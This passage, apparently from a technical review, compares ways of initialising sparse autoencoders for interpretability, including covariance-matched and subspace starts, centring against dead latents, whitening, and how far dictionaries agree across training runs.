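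Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use singular vectors only to choose a subspace. They draw random atoms and project them onto the space spanned by the leading singular vectors, which form the columns of V:

$$W_{\text{dec}} \leftarrow V V^\top W_{\text{dec}}$$

The method then copies the result into the encoder. The dictionary can have any number of atoms, and they need not be orthogonal. If V includes all d singular vectors, the projection changes nothing and the starting dictionary is an ordinary random one. The method helps mainly where activations vary little outside a small number of dimensions, as in the outputs of attention layers.

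### Random vectors that match the covariance

Korznikov and colleagues keep somewhat more information. They estimate the covariance matrix Σ from the activations of 100,000 tokens, draw vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and rescale each vector to length 1. The atoms are random but tend towards the directions in which activations vary most.

Covariance-matched vectors don't reflect which features occur together. Suppose there are 2,000 orthogonal features, all equally common and equally strong, with 20 in each input. A covariance-matched vector is a random mixture of all 2,000 and has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with each. A data point has a cosine of 0.22 with each of its 20 features and near zero with the others. If activations varied equally in all directions, covariance matching would be the same as an ordinary random start.

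Covariance-matched vectors are a useful control for datapoint initialisation. Bhargava and colleagues' intuition that the starting weights should follow the uneven spread of the activations applies equally to them. If the two starts worked equally well, the spread alone would explain the benefit, rather than the particular features in each data point. Neither group reports this comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues did compare covariance-matched with uniformly random directions, in SAEs where either the atoms or the encoder directions stayed fixed while training adjusted the rest. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, the averages over three runs were:

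| Fixed part | Source of the directions | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Atoms | Covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder | Uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Encoder | Covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

Matching the covariance clearly improved reconstruction when the atoms were fixed, but it made little difference to probing or editing. With JumpReLU SAEs, covariance-matched atoms again explained more variance but did slightly worse on probing and editing.

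When the encoder was fixed, matching the covariance reduced explained variance from 0.609 to about zero in the JumpReLU version. The drop was much smaller on layer 19, from 0.562 to 0.523 with BatchTopK. Matching the covariance probably hurts a fixed encoder because the matched directions all lean towards the same few high-variance directions. This helps decoder atoms reproduce the largest part of the activations, but it makes many encoder directions respond to the same thing. Datapoint initialisation uses the same vectors for the encoder and decoder, so it may give the encoder a worse start than the decoder, although training can correct this.

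### Whether the latents become easier to interpret

No published study seems to have trained SAEs on a real language model, some starting from data points and others from random vectors but otherwise identical, and compared how interpretable their latents are. Bhargava and colleagues report only L0 and squared error. Korznikov and colleagues measure interpretability, but they started all their fully trained SAEs from uniformly random directions and don't report separate automated interpretability scores for the two kinds of random direction.

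The closest test is by Wang, Ge and colleagues, who compared how monosemantic the latents were with an ordinary random start and with their subspace start. They report that the subspace start left more latents alive while preserving their quality. This is evidence that using data this way doesn't harm interpretability, but the atoms still start as random vectors within the subspace, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when each atom starts as a particular activation.

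A proper test would also need to keep L0 equal, for example by using TopK with the same k for both initialisations. Datapoint initialisation lowered L0 in Anthropic's SAEs, so a difference in interpretability could otherwise come from the lower L0 rather than the starting directions.

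## Centring, thresholds and low-dimensional activations

Datapoint initialisation subtracts the mean from each sampled activation before using it as an atom. The mean also matters for a random start, because a large mean can determine before training begins which latents ever fire.

### How an offset kills latents

A latent with encoder direction w and no biases has the value w·x before the sparsity rule applies. This value is its *pre-activation*. If μ is the mean activation, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

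$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is a fixed shift, the same for every input. Only the second part depends on what the input contains.

Suppose the activations have a mean of (10, 0), and each one lies at a distance of 1 from it, in any direction. The mean is then ten times as large as the variation. An SAE with four latents and k = 2 gives these values on two of the inputs:

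| Latent | Encoder direction | Shift w·μ | Value on (11, 0) | Value on (9.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.96, 0.28) | 9.6 | 10.56 | 9.25 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | 6.6 | 6.28 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −6 | −6.6 | −5 |

The variation can move each value by at most 1 from its shift, so latents 1 and 2 have the two largest values on every possible input. Latent 3 is sometimes positive but never in the top two, and latent 4 is never positive. Neither fires, so neither gets a gradient from the reconstruction loss.

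If the SAE first subtracts (10, 0), latents 1 and 2 still have the two largest values on the first input, 0.96 and 0.6. On the second input the four values become −0.35, 0.28, 0.8 and 1, so latents 3 and 4 have the two largest.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in May 2026 by Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou, measures the offset with a single number:

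$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. In the example γ is 10, provided the inputs lie evenly around the mean.

The expected share of dead latents at a random start follows from γ. In d dimensions, the shift of a random encoder direction is roughly normal with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, while the varying part has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. Over 100,000 inputs, the varying part reaches at most about 4.26 of its standard deviations. A latent whose shift is further below zero than that never becomes positive. The number of dimensions cancels, and the expected share of such latents is

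$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. Under TopK a latent must also reach the k largest of n values, and the share that never does is about

$$\Phi(t-4.26/\gamma), \qquad t=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$$

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42. At γ = 5, about 20% of latents are never positive and 94% never reach the top 64. At γ = 10, these shares are about a third and 98%. As γ grows further, the share that is never positive approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The share that never reaches the top 64 approaches 99.2%, which leaves only the 64 latents most closely aligned with the mean.

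Simon and colleagues checked this on 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Layers with a higher γ had more dead latents at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. The formula overestimates deaths in some layers of ESM3, a protein model, because rare extreme inputs activate latents that would stay inactive on normally distributed data. To calculate γ, they first scaled all activations to the same length. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, an image model, was −0.61, which has the wrong sign.

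The problem mostly affects models other than language models. γ is below 1 in GPT-2 but about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The researchers trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they chose, but on many protein and image models even their best settings left most latents dead.

Starting b_pre at the centre of the activations removes the shift. On ESM3, this change alone cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to almost zero. On AlphaFold3, the share fell from 98% to less than 5%. The advantage lasted through training. At the end of training in a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead with the ordinary method, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring.

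### Why training is slow to remove the offset

Since b_pre is trainable, gradient descent could in principle learn the mean. Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. At γ = 5 or less, b_pre reached about 99% of the mean after 200,000 steps. At γ = 20 it reached only about 90% after 2 million steps, and at γ of 30 or more it reached 50 to 70%, with 75 to 90% of latents still dead.

The bias is slow because the latents learn the mean first. When the inputs are large, a small change in an encoder direction has a large effect, whereas a change in the bias has the same effect at any scale. Once a few latents reproduce the mean, little error remains to push the bias towards it. At γ = 20, when the researchers froze all the latents, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the latents trained too, the bias reached 87% after a million steps.

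Latents that were inactive because they fell outside the top k recovered much sooner, within about 200,000 steps at γ = 20. The values of the latents in the top k fell once those latents had captured the mean, which let others enter. But the same fall pushed some active latents below zero, where only a change in the bias could revive them.

This explains why the auxiliary loss works on some models and not others. The loss applies a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent with a negative pre-activation. It can keep pre-activations from falling below zero during training, but it can't revive latents whose pre-activations started there, and these make up most of the dead latents at high γ.

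Recovery time also depends on the absolute size of the mean. One layer of ESM3 and one of AlphaFold3 each had a γ of about 15 and about 98% dead latents at the start, but the mean activation was about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were still dead for ESM3 and 98% for AlphaFold3.

### What the surviving latents detect

Simon and colleagues also examined whether centring made latents more useful, which a count of live latents can't establish. On synthetic data with a γ of 40, centring brought the atoms much closer to the true features. For ESM3 they took 187 known biological concepts, such as annotated regions of proteins, and counted how many had at least one latent that detected them well (an F1 score above 0.7):

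| Latents in the SAE | Concepts found, not centred | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE thus found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. For each latent, a second test used another model to score the similarity among the inputs that activate it most strongly. On ESM3, about twice as many latents scored above 0.5 after centring.

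These gains apply to the dictionary as a whole and don't show that the typical live latent became clearer. The uncentred SAE in the second test had about 1,400 live latents, while about 5,000 had a non-zero score after centring. If the number of high-scoring latents only doubled, their share of live latents fell. Both tests also used models with very high death rates. Centring barely changed the number of dead latents in GPT-2 and Pythia, so there is less reason to expect a gain in those models.

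### Setting the biases

Starting b_pre at the centre works because the SAE subtracts b_pre from its input before encoding, a design that Stevens calls a pre-encoder bias. Some SAEs only add a bias after decoding. Setting that bias to the mean leaves the encoder's input off-centre, so the encoder biases have to cancel the shift.

The centre can be either the mean or the geometric median. The median is less sensitive to extreme values: the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 have a mean of 20 but a median of 3. In 15 of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues tested, the two nearly coincided. In the other four, a few tokens with extremely long activations pulled the mean away from the rest. The share of latents dead at the start, in the layer of each model where the choice mattered most, was:

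| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Centring on the mean was worse than not centring at all in three of the four cases. The geometric median is therefore the safer choice, and 500 tokens were enough to estimate it. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a guide to training software, also recommends the geometric median but gives no test results.

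Neither is always necessary. In April 2024 Conerly and colleagues described a way to train ReLU SAEs on language models. It started both biases at zero and ended with less than 1% of latents dead. They changed several things at once to lower the loss and didn't test every change separately. The offset in their activations may simply have been small.

Setting the encoder bias is another way to make latents fire. In the January 2025 setup of Conerly and colleagues, each of the m latents gets a bias that makes it fire on a fraction 10,000/m of a data sample, which is 1% for a million latents. For example, if a latent's threshold is 0.1 and its pre-activation exceeds 3.1 on 1% of the sample, its bias should be −3. The calculation uses the full pre-activation, including w·μ, so it corrects for the offset. Unlike centring, it also corrects for latents whose pre-activations vary unusually little.

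About 10,000 latents then fire on each input. This is far more than the trained autoencoder should use, so a sparsity penalty that grows throughout training reduces the number. The rule can't apply to a dictionary with fewer than 10,000 latents, because each latent would have to fire on more than 100% of inputs. The evidence for the rule is the team's own judgement. The team writes that "we think" it is important for avoiding dead latents, but says it hasn't extensively tested its choices.

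OpenMOSS recommends a simpler rule, which bases the encoder bias on the latent's average pre-activation. That average is w·μ, so subtracting it has the same effect as centring on the mean. OpenMOSS again gives no measurements. Gao and colleagues tested whether a TopK SAE needs encoder biases. On GPT-2 small, removing them slowed training slightly but didn't change the final error. However, their SAEs were already centred on the geometric median at the start of training, so the encoder biases had little offset left to correct.

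### The encoder's direction and length

Copying the atoms into the encoder is better supported. To see why it helps, suppose a latent fires with value z on input x, but its atom is at right angles to x. Its output can't reproduce any of x, so it adds z² to the squared error, and gradient descent pushes z towards zero. In thousands of dimensions, an atom drawn independently of the encoder direction will be nearly at right angles to most of the inputs that make the latent fire. An atom equal to the encoder direction points partly towards every input that makes the latent fire, so a small output lowers the error.

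Gao and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with and without the copied encoder and the auxiliary loss. When they used either or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. The comparison was controlled, but it covered only one small model.

The copy is only a starting point. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained an SAE on a one-layer language model and reported in a comment on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, that the median cosine between a latent's encoder direction and its atom was only 0.5 after training. Nanda attributes this to the encoder having to avoid responding to similar features, while the atom only has to match its own feature.

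The starting length of these vectors matters least. OpenMOSS recommends searching for the best length by trying several, measuring the untrained SAE's reconstruction error on a batch of activations for each, and keeping the one with the lowest error. But when Wang, Ge and colleagues, who work in the OpenMOSS team, ran such a search, they found that the length had little impact within a reasonable range. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier result for copied encoders. The search takes little compute and is probably harmless, but it is unlikely to determine whether an SAE works.

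### When activations occupy few dimensions

Centring doesn't help if the activations barely vary in most directions. Suppose centred activations have a standard deviation of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Latents with encoder directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.995) both respond almost entirely to the first axis, but the second latent responds an eighth as strongly. It is largest on the same inputs as the first, so it almost never outranks it. With thousands of random latents, a small group can have the largest activations on nearly every input.

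*Effective rank* measures how many dimensions the activations really use. Wang and colleagues take the singular values s_1, …, s_d of the centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, and calculate

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The result is d if the activations vary equally in all d directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. Simon and colleagues use variances instead of singular values, which gives lower figures. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, using singular values gives 1.36 and using variances gives 1.06, so percentages from the two papers aren't comparable.

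Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

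SAEs trained on attention outputs also had more dead latents. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B, 90% were dead for the attention output of layer 7, compared with 7% for the residual stream. At layer 23 the figures were 70% and 0.3%. But effective rank can't fully explain how many latents die, because 46% were dead for the residual stream at layer 15, where its effective rank was nearly the same as at the other two layers. The mean offset may contribute, because these SAEs started with both biases at zero. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

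### Active Subspace Initialisation

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialisation, projects random atoms onto the leading singular vectors of the centred activations and copies the result into the encoder. Training then updates all the weights as usual.

For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, they usually kept 768 directions, but any number from about 256 to 2,048 worked. With far fewer, the atoms became crowded and missed part of what they had to reproduce. Projecting onto a random subspace made every measure worse, so the benefit comes from the data and not from merely having fewer dimensions.

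The method improved reconstruction as well as the number of live latents. These are the results for TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Dead latents, layer 7 | Unexplained variance, layer 7 | Dead latents, layer 15 | Unexplained variance, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 25,836 | 32.9% | 16,144 | 33.4% |
| Random start with auxiliary loss | 98 | 29.8% | 55 | 32.2% |
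| Active Subspace Initialisation | 5,308 | 28.9% | 4 | 31.7% |

The gain over the auxiliary loss is small but consistent. It was statistically significant over 15 random seeds at layer 15, and the ranking was the same at two layers of Qwen3-8B. At layer 7 the subspace start reconstructed best even though it left 5,308 latents dead, 54 times as many as the auxiliary loss. Many of the latents that the auxiliary loss keeps alive evidently contribute little to the reconstruction.

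In the largest SAEs, which had about a million latents, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. This required changing the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) as well as the starting weights. At this size, the subspace start alone left more latents dead than the auxiliary loss did, although it still had the lower reconstruction error.

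The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. These become outdated while a latent is silent, and when it next fires, they can cause a step large enough to silence it again. SparseAdam updates a latent's averages and weights only when the latent has a non-zero gradient. The fall from 87% to below 1% therefore comes from both a better start and an optimiser that does less damage to rarely active latents.

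The subspace start made almost no difference on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations fill most of the space. It also failed when training began with many active latents and reduced the number gradually, because the latents drifted out of the subspace before the code became sparse. The 10,000/m rule for encoder biases makes training begin this way, so it is a poor match for the subspace start. Wang and colleagues suggest training on activations reduced to their leading principal components until the code is sparse enough, then continuing in the full space.

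### Whitening for extreme cases

In a few layers, the variance is so concentrated that starting the weights in a subspace can't help. Simon and colleagues found the worst case in Evo1, a model of genomes, where four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 96% to 73%, but 58% were still dead after training. Active Subspace Initialisation worked only with one or two directions, which confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane. With more directions, the strongest component still determined which latents activated.

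Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, left no latents dead at the start in Evo1 or any other model tested. Rescaling each original coordinate separately still left 49% of latents dead in Evo1, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

Whitening has the drawback of also changing which errors the loss penalises, but partial whitening may be enough to remove dead latents. Simon and colleagues raised the variance in each direction to the power 1 − α, so that α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 is full whitening. In Evo1, the dead latents were gone once α reached about 0.6. At that setting, a direction that had 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much, so the loss still gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. These results are for untrained SAEs, and the researchers didn't test whether whitening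 made Evo1's latents easier to interpret.

They recommend whitening when the effective rank, as they define it, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Besides Evo1, the first layers of several protein and image models fell below this threshold. In those layers, centring alone left 21 to 26% of latents dead at the start. None of the language models came close to the threshold.

### Live latents without a clear meaning

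A latent counts as live if it fires at all, however rarely. In Nanda's SAE, no latent was dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. Nanda could not work out what the shared direction represented.

In February 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team proposed an explanation for why such latents converge on the same encoder direction. The latents never learn a useful atom, so the loss pushes their values down whenever they fire. Most of their encoder weights shrink towards zero, except those on neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Subtracting b_pre leaves these neurons with a nearly constant value, so weights of the opposite sign lower a latent's pre-activation on every input. The loss pushes all the latents towards these same weights because they stop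 the latents from firing.

A latent that isn't dead can still fire too often. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but their L0 was above 640 when the target was 64. The Anthropic team had a related problem when it replaced the L1 penalty with one that doesn't shrink large values. The new SAEs gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to too many latents firing very often, some on more than 10% of inputs.

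Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of latents from the two kinds of start. They drew 50 latents from an SAE with an ordinary random start and 50 from one with a subspace start, then rated the consistency of each latent's examples from 1 to 5 without knowing which SAE it came from. Thirty latents from the random start and 31 from the subspace start scored 4 or 5. A sample this small could miss a modest difference. Taken at face value, the result means the subspace start produced more clear latents only because more of its latents were alive.

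## Whether training keeps or overrides the starting dictionary

Researchers test whether training always ends at the same dictionary by training an SAE several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices, and comparing the finished dictionaries. If it always did, the starting weights would affect only how long training took and how many latents died during it.

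### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed, with the same data in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case.

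Two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For an SAE with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. The share of latents with a match in at least one other run grew slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement between runs fell with more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training.

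Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. The average automated interpretability score over all latents was 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it shows that a single run can miss an interpretable latent, but not how often this happens.

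They attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss. TopK may make this worse because its selection is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the weights can replace one active latent with another. An earlier post from EleutherAI, the research group where both work, had suggested absorption as a cause, since different runs might merge different features at a similar loss. In the later paper, they consider this unlikely to be the main cause because absorption increases with longer training and a lower L0, while disagreement decreases.

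### Conflicting results for TopK

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They trained seven types of SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, paired the atoms from different runs, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK scored about 0.80, making it one of the most consistent types and more consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

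Three differences help reconcile the 0.80 with the earlier results. It is an average cosine rather than a share of latents, so a minority of latents could still lack a good match. It covers only the atoms, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so the figure is closer to a best case than to what ordinary training would give.

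Song and colleagues' ranking conflicts with that of Paulo and Belrose, who found TopK less consistent than L1. Dead latents may explain part of the conflict. The reconstruction loss never moves a dead latent's atom, so the atom will rarely have a close match in a run with a different random start. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, and these lowered the SAEs' average consistency. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose have suggested a similar explanation.

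A larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with identical data and different starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

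| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At a similar L0, the L1 SAE was much more stable than TopK but reconstructed less well. JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK, and its explained variance was less than one percentage point lower.

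Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Their uniqueness theorem, whose conditions are similar to those of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, guarantees a single dictionary for a specially chosen set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. Their toy problem has 16 features and k = 3, which would require 940,800 examples. They used only 50,000, too few for the guarantee to apply, but TopK still recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an L1 SAE.

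Runs agreed less when the number of latents did not match the number of features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average cosine with the true features was still 0.95, but the cosine between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent one feature and different runs ended up with different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

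Agreement was also lower for rare features. On Pythia-160M, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for latents that fired more than 26,700 times. The features that contribute least to the squared error therefore have the atoms that depend most on the seed.

### What unstable latents have in common

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable latents matter little but are linked to real structure. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned word fragments more often. Zeroing a group of stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than zeroing a group of unstable latents four times as large.

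Yet the unstable atoms of different runs covered nearly the same part of the activation space. The main directions calculated from one run's unstable atoms described another run's unstable atoms almost as well as they described its own. The individual atoms differed because each run divided this shared region differently.

A toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can cover a plane. The circle of weekdays has the same ambiguity.

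The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The unstable atoms had an effective rank of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. This is still far above the rank of a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

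The researchers also pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 atoms that had reappeared most often as the starting dictionary for a new SAE. After brief training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE started from the least reproducible atoms remained much worse, so brief training couldn't make up for a bad starting dictionary. Training also partly undid the good starting dictionary by moving some of its atoms towards less reproducible directions. Those directions presumably help to lower the error, which would explain why ordinary training keeps producing them.

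Such a start takes a lot of compute because it requires several trained SAEs. K-means centroids also give every run the same starting dictionary, but with much less compute.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed to solve the problem of unstable dictionaries by tying atoms to the data throughout training. They were working on image models, where they found that two TopK runs could differ sharply. In their method, the dictionary is

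$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=1,\quad \|\Lambda_i\|_2\le\delta$$

Each row of C is a k-means centroid of the activations, and each row of D is an atom. The product WC makes every atom a weighted average of centroids. For example, the centroids (4, 0) and (0, 2) with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the atom (3, 0.5). The correction Λ can then move the atom up to a distance δ from that point. Training adjusts W and Λ but keeps the centroids fixed.

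With Λ = 0, atoms can't leave the convex hull of the centroids, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Fel and colleagues reason that an atom free to point anywhere may end up in a direction unrelated to the data, and that small changes to the data or the starting weights can then lead to a very different dictionary. They used 32,000 centroids and added the correction Λ because a strict version, with Λ = 0, reconstructed less well.

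On DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine between paired atoms from different runs was 0.927 for the archetypal SAE and 0.542 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%. Older methods such as convex matrix factorisation were as stable as the archetypal SAE but explained much less of the variance.

Fel and colleagues also measured how closely atoms matched the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise its classes, a test that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. With 32,000 atoms on the ResNet model, the average best cosine similarity was 0.62 for the archetypal SAE and 0.31 for TopK.

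The second test used images made by combining four objects, and measured how well the best single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE reached about 94% accuracy and TopK about 81%. The datasets had 9 to 20 kinds of object, so if the four objects in an image are always different, a latent that never fires would score between 56% and 80%. The archetypal SAE's advantage is therefore larger than it looks from the raw percentages.

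However, neither test separates the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting dictionary. In the published code, W begins as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each atom starts as a different centroid. Fel and colleagues didn't test an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same centroids.

### Removing the constraint

Brzozowski and Chung made that comparison in June 2026, but measured only reconstruction and agreement between runs. They used the example code published with archetypal SAEs, which trains on DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They centred the activations in both cases.

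The first two of their four versions were an ordinary TopK SAE with a random start and a full archetypal SAE. The third was an archetypal SAE without its constraint: W stayed fixed and Λ could grow without limit, so the atoms started at the centroids and could then move anywhere. The fourth was an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same centroids. The distance is one minus the average cosine between paired atoms from two runs, so lower values mean closer agreement:

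| Version | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, same centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because the two versions perform the same calculation. They aren't independent confirmations of each other.

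Removing the constraint improved reconstruction and made the runs agree more closely, so the constraint can't have produced the agreement here. The runs agree because they share a starting point. Two archetypal runs with the same centroids have identical dictionaries before training, so the distance between them starts at zero.

The k-means start slightly lowered explained variance on Pythia-160M, from 0.937 to 0.914. On DINOv2 the difference was only 0.003. The archetypal constraint lowered explained variance much more on Pythia-160M, to 0.758.

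These results support starting runs from the same dictionary, but they don't establish that the dictionary should come from data. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids lie near dense regions of the activations, so atoms move less during training and the order of the data matters less. Testing this would require two runs that start from the same *random* dictionary, which they did not include. If those runs agreed just as closely, the benefit would come from sharing a dictionary, regardless of its source. They also did not compare runs whose centroids came from different samples or different k-means seeds.

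Starting SAEs from the same random weights can produce misleading results. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

Latents that hardly move during training, such as dead ones, lower the measured agreement between runs with different random starts. They raise it when the runs share a start, because their atoms are then nearly the same in both runs. The comparison doesn't distinguish these latents from those that training moved to the same place.

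The study is also limited to one class of images and one layer of one small language model, and it uses only the example code's settings. The archetypal SAE's distance of 0.243 on DINOv2 is much larger than the 0.073 implied by the result of Fel and colleagues. They trained on far more images, and the constraint might do better under their conditions. Brzozowski and Chung didn't score the interpretability of any of the four versions, so the agreement they measured doesn't show whether centroids lead to clearer latents. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

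### Stability and stabilisation

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish *stability*, which is agreement between two runs at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, which is convergence of runs that started apart. A shared start can produce stability by itself, so only stabilisation is evidence that the data led both runs to the same dictionary.

To tell them apart, the researchers measured the distance between runs throughout training. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 20 on 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations. Here the distance is one minus the average cosine between each atom and its closest atom in the other run. Letting several atoms share a match makes this quicker to calculate.

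Two ordinary TopK runs with different random starts began far apart and steadily approached each other, ending at a distance of about 0.17. The distance between two archetypal runs with the usual start was zero throughout, which left no convergence to observe. In a third comparison, the archetypal runs kept the same centroids but drew W and Λ at random. Their distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, about twice the final distance between the ordinary TopK runs, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this experiment.

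The flat line at zero fits poorly with the ablation, where archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M had a distance of 0.170. The two experiments differed in training data, training length and distance measure, but the paper doesn't explain why the distance between two runs stayed at zero in one experiment but not in the other.

Stabilisation is stronger evidence than stability, but it doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. If the loss favours absorption, runs with different starts can converge on the same absorbed atoms.

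### When the mean inflates agreement

Cosines can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Suppose two centred centroids are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. If the mean activation is (3, 0, 0), the same centroids without centring are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the shared mean raises their cosine to 9/10.

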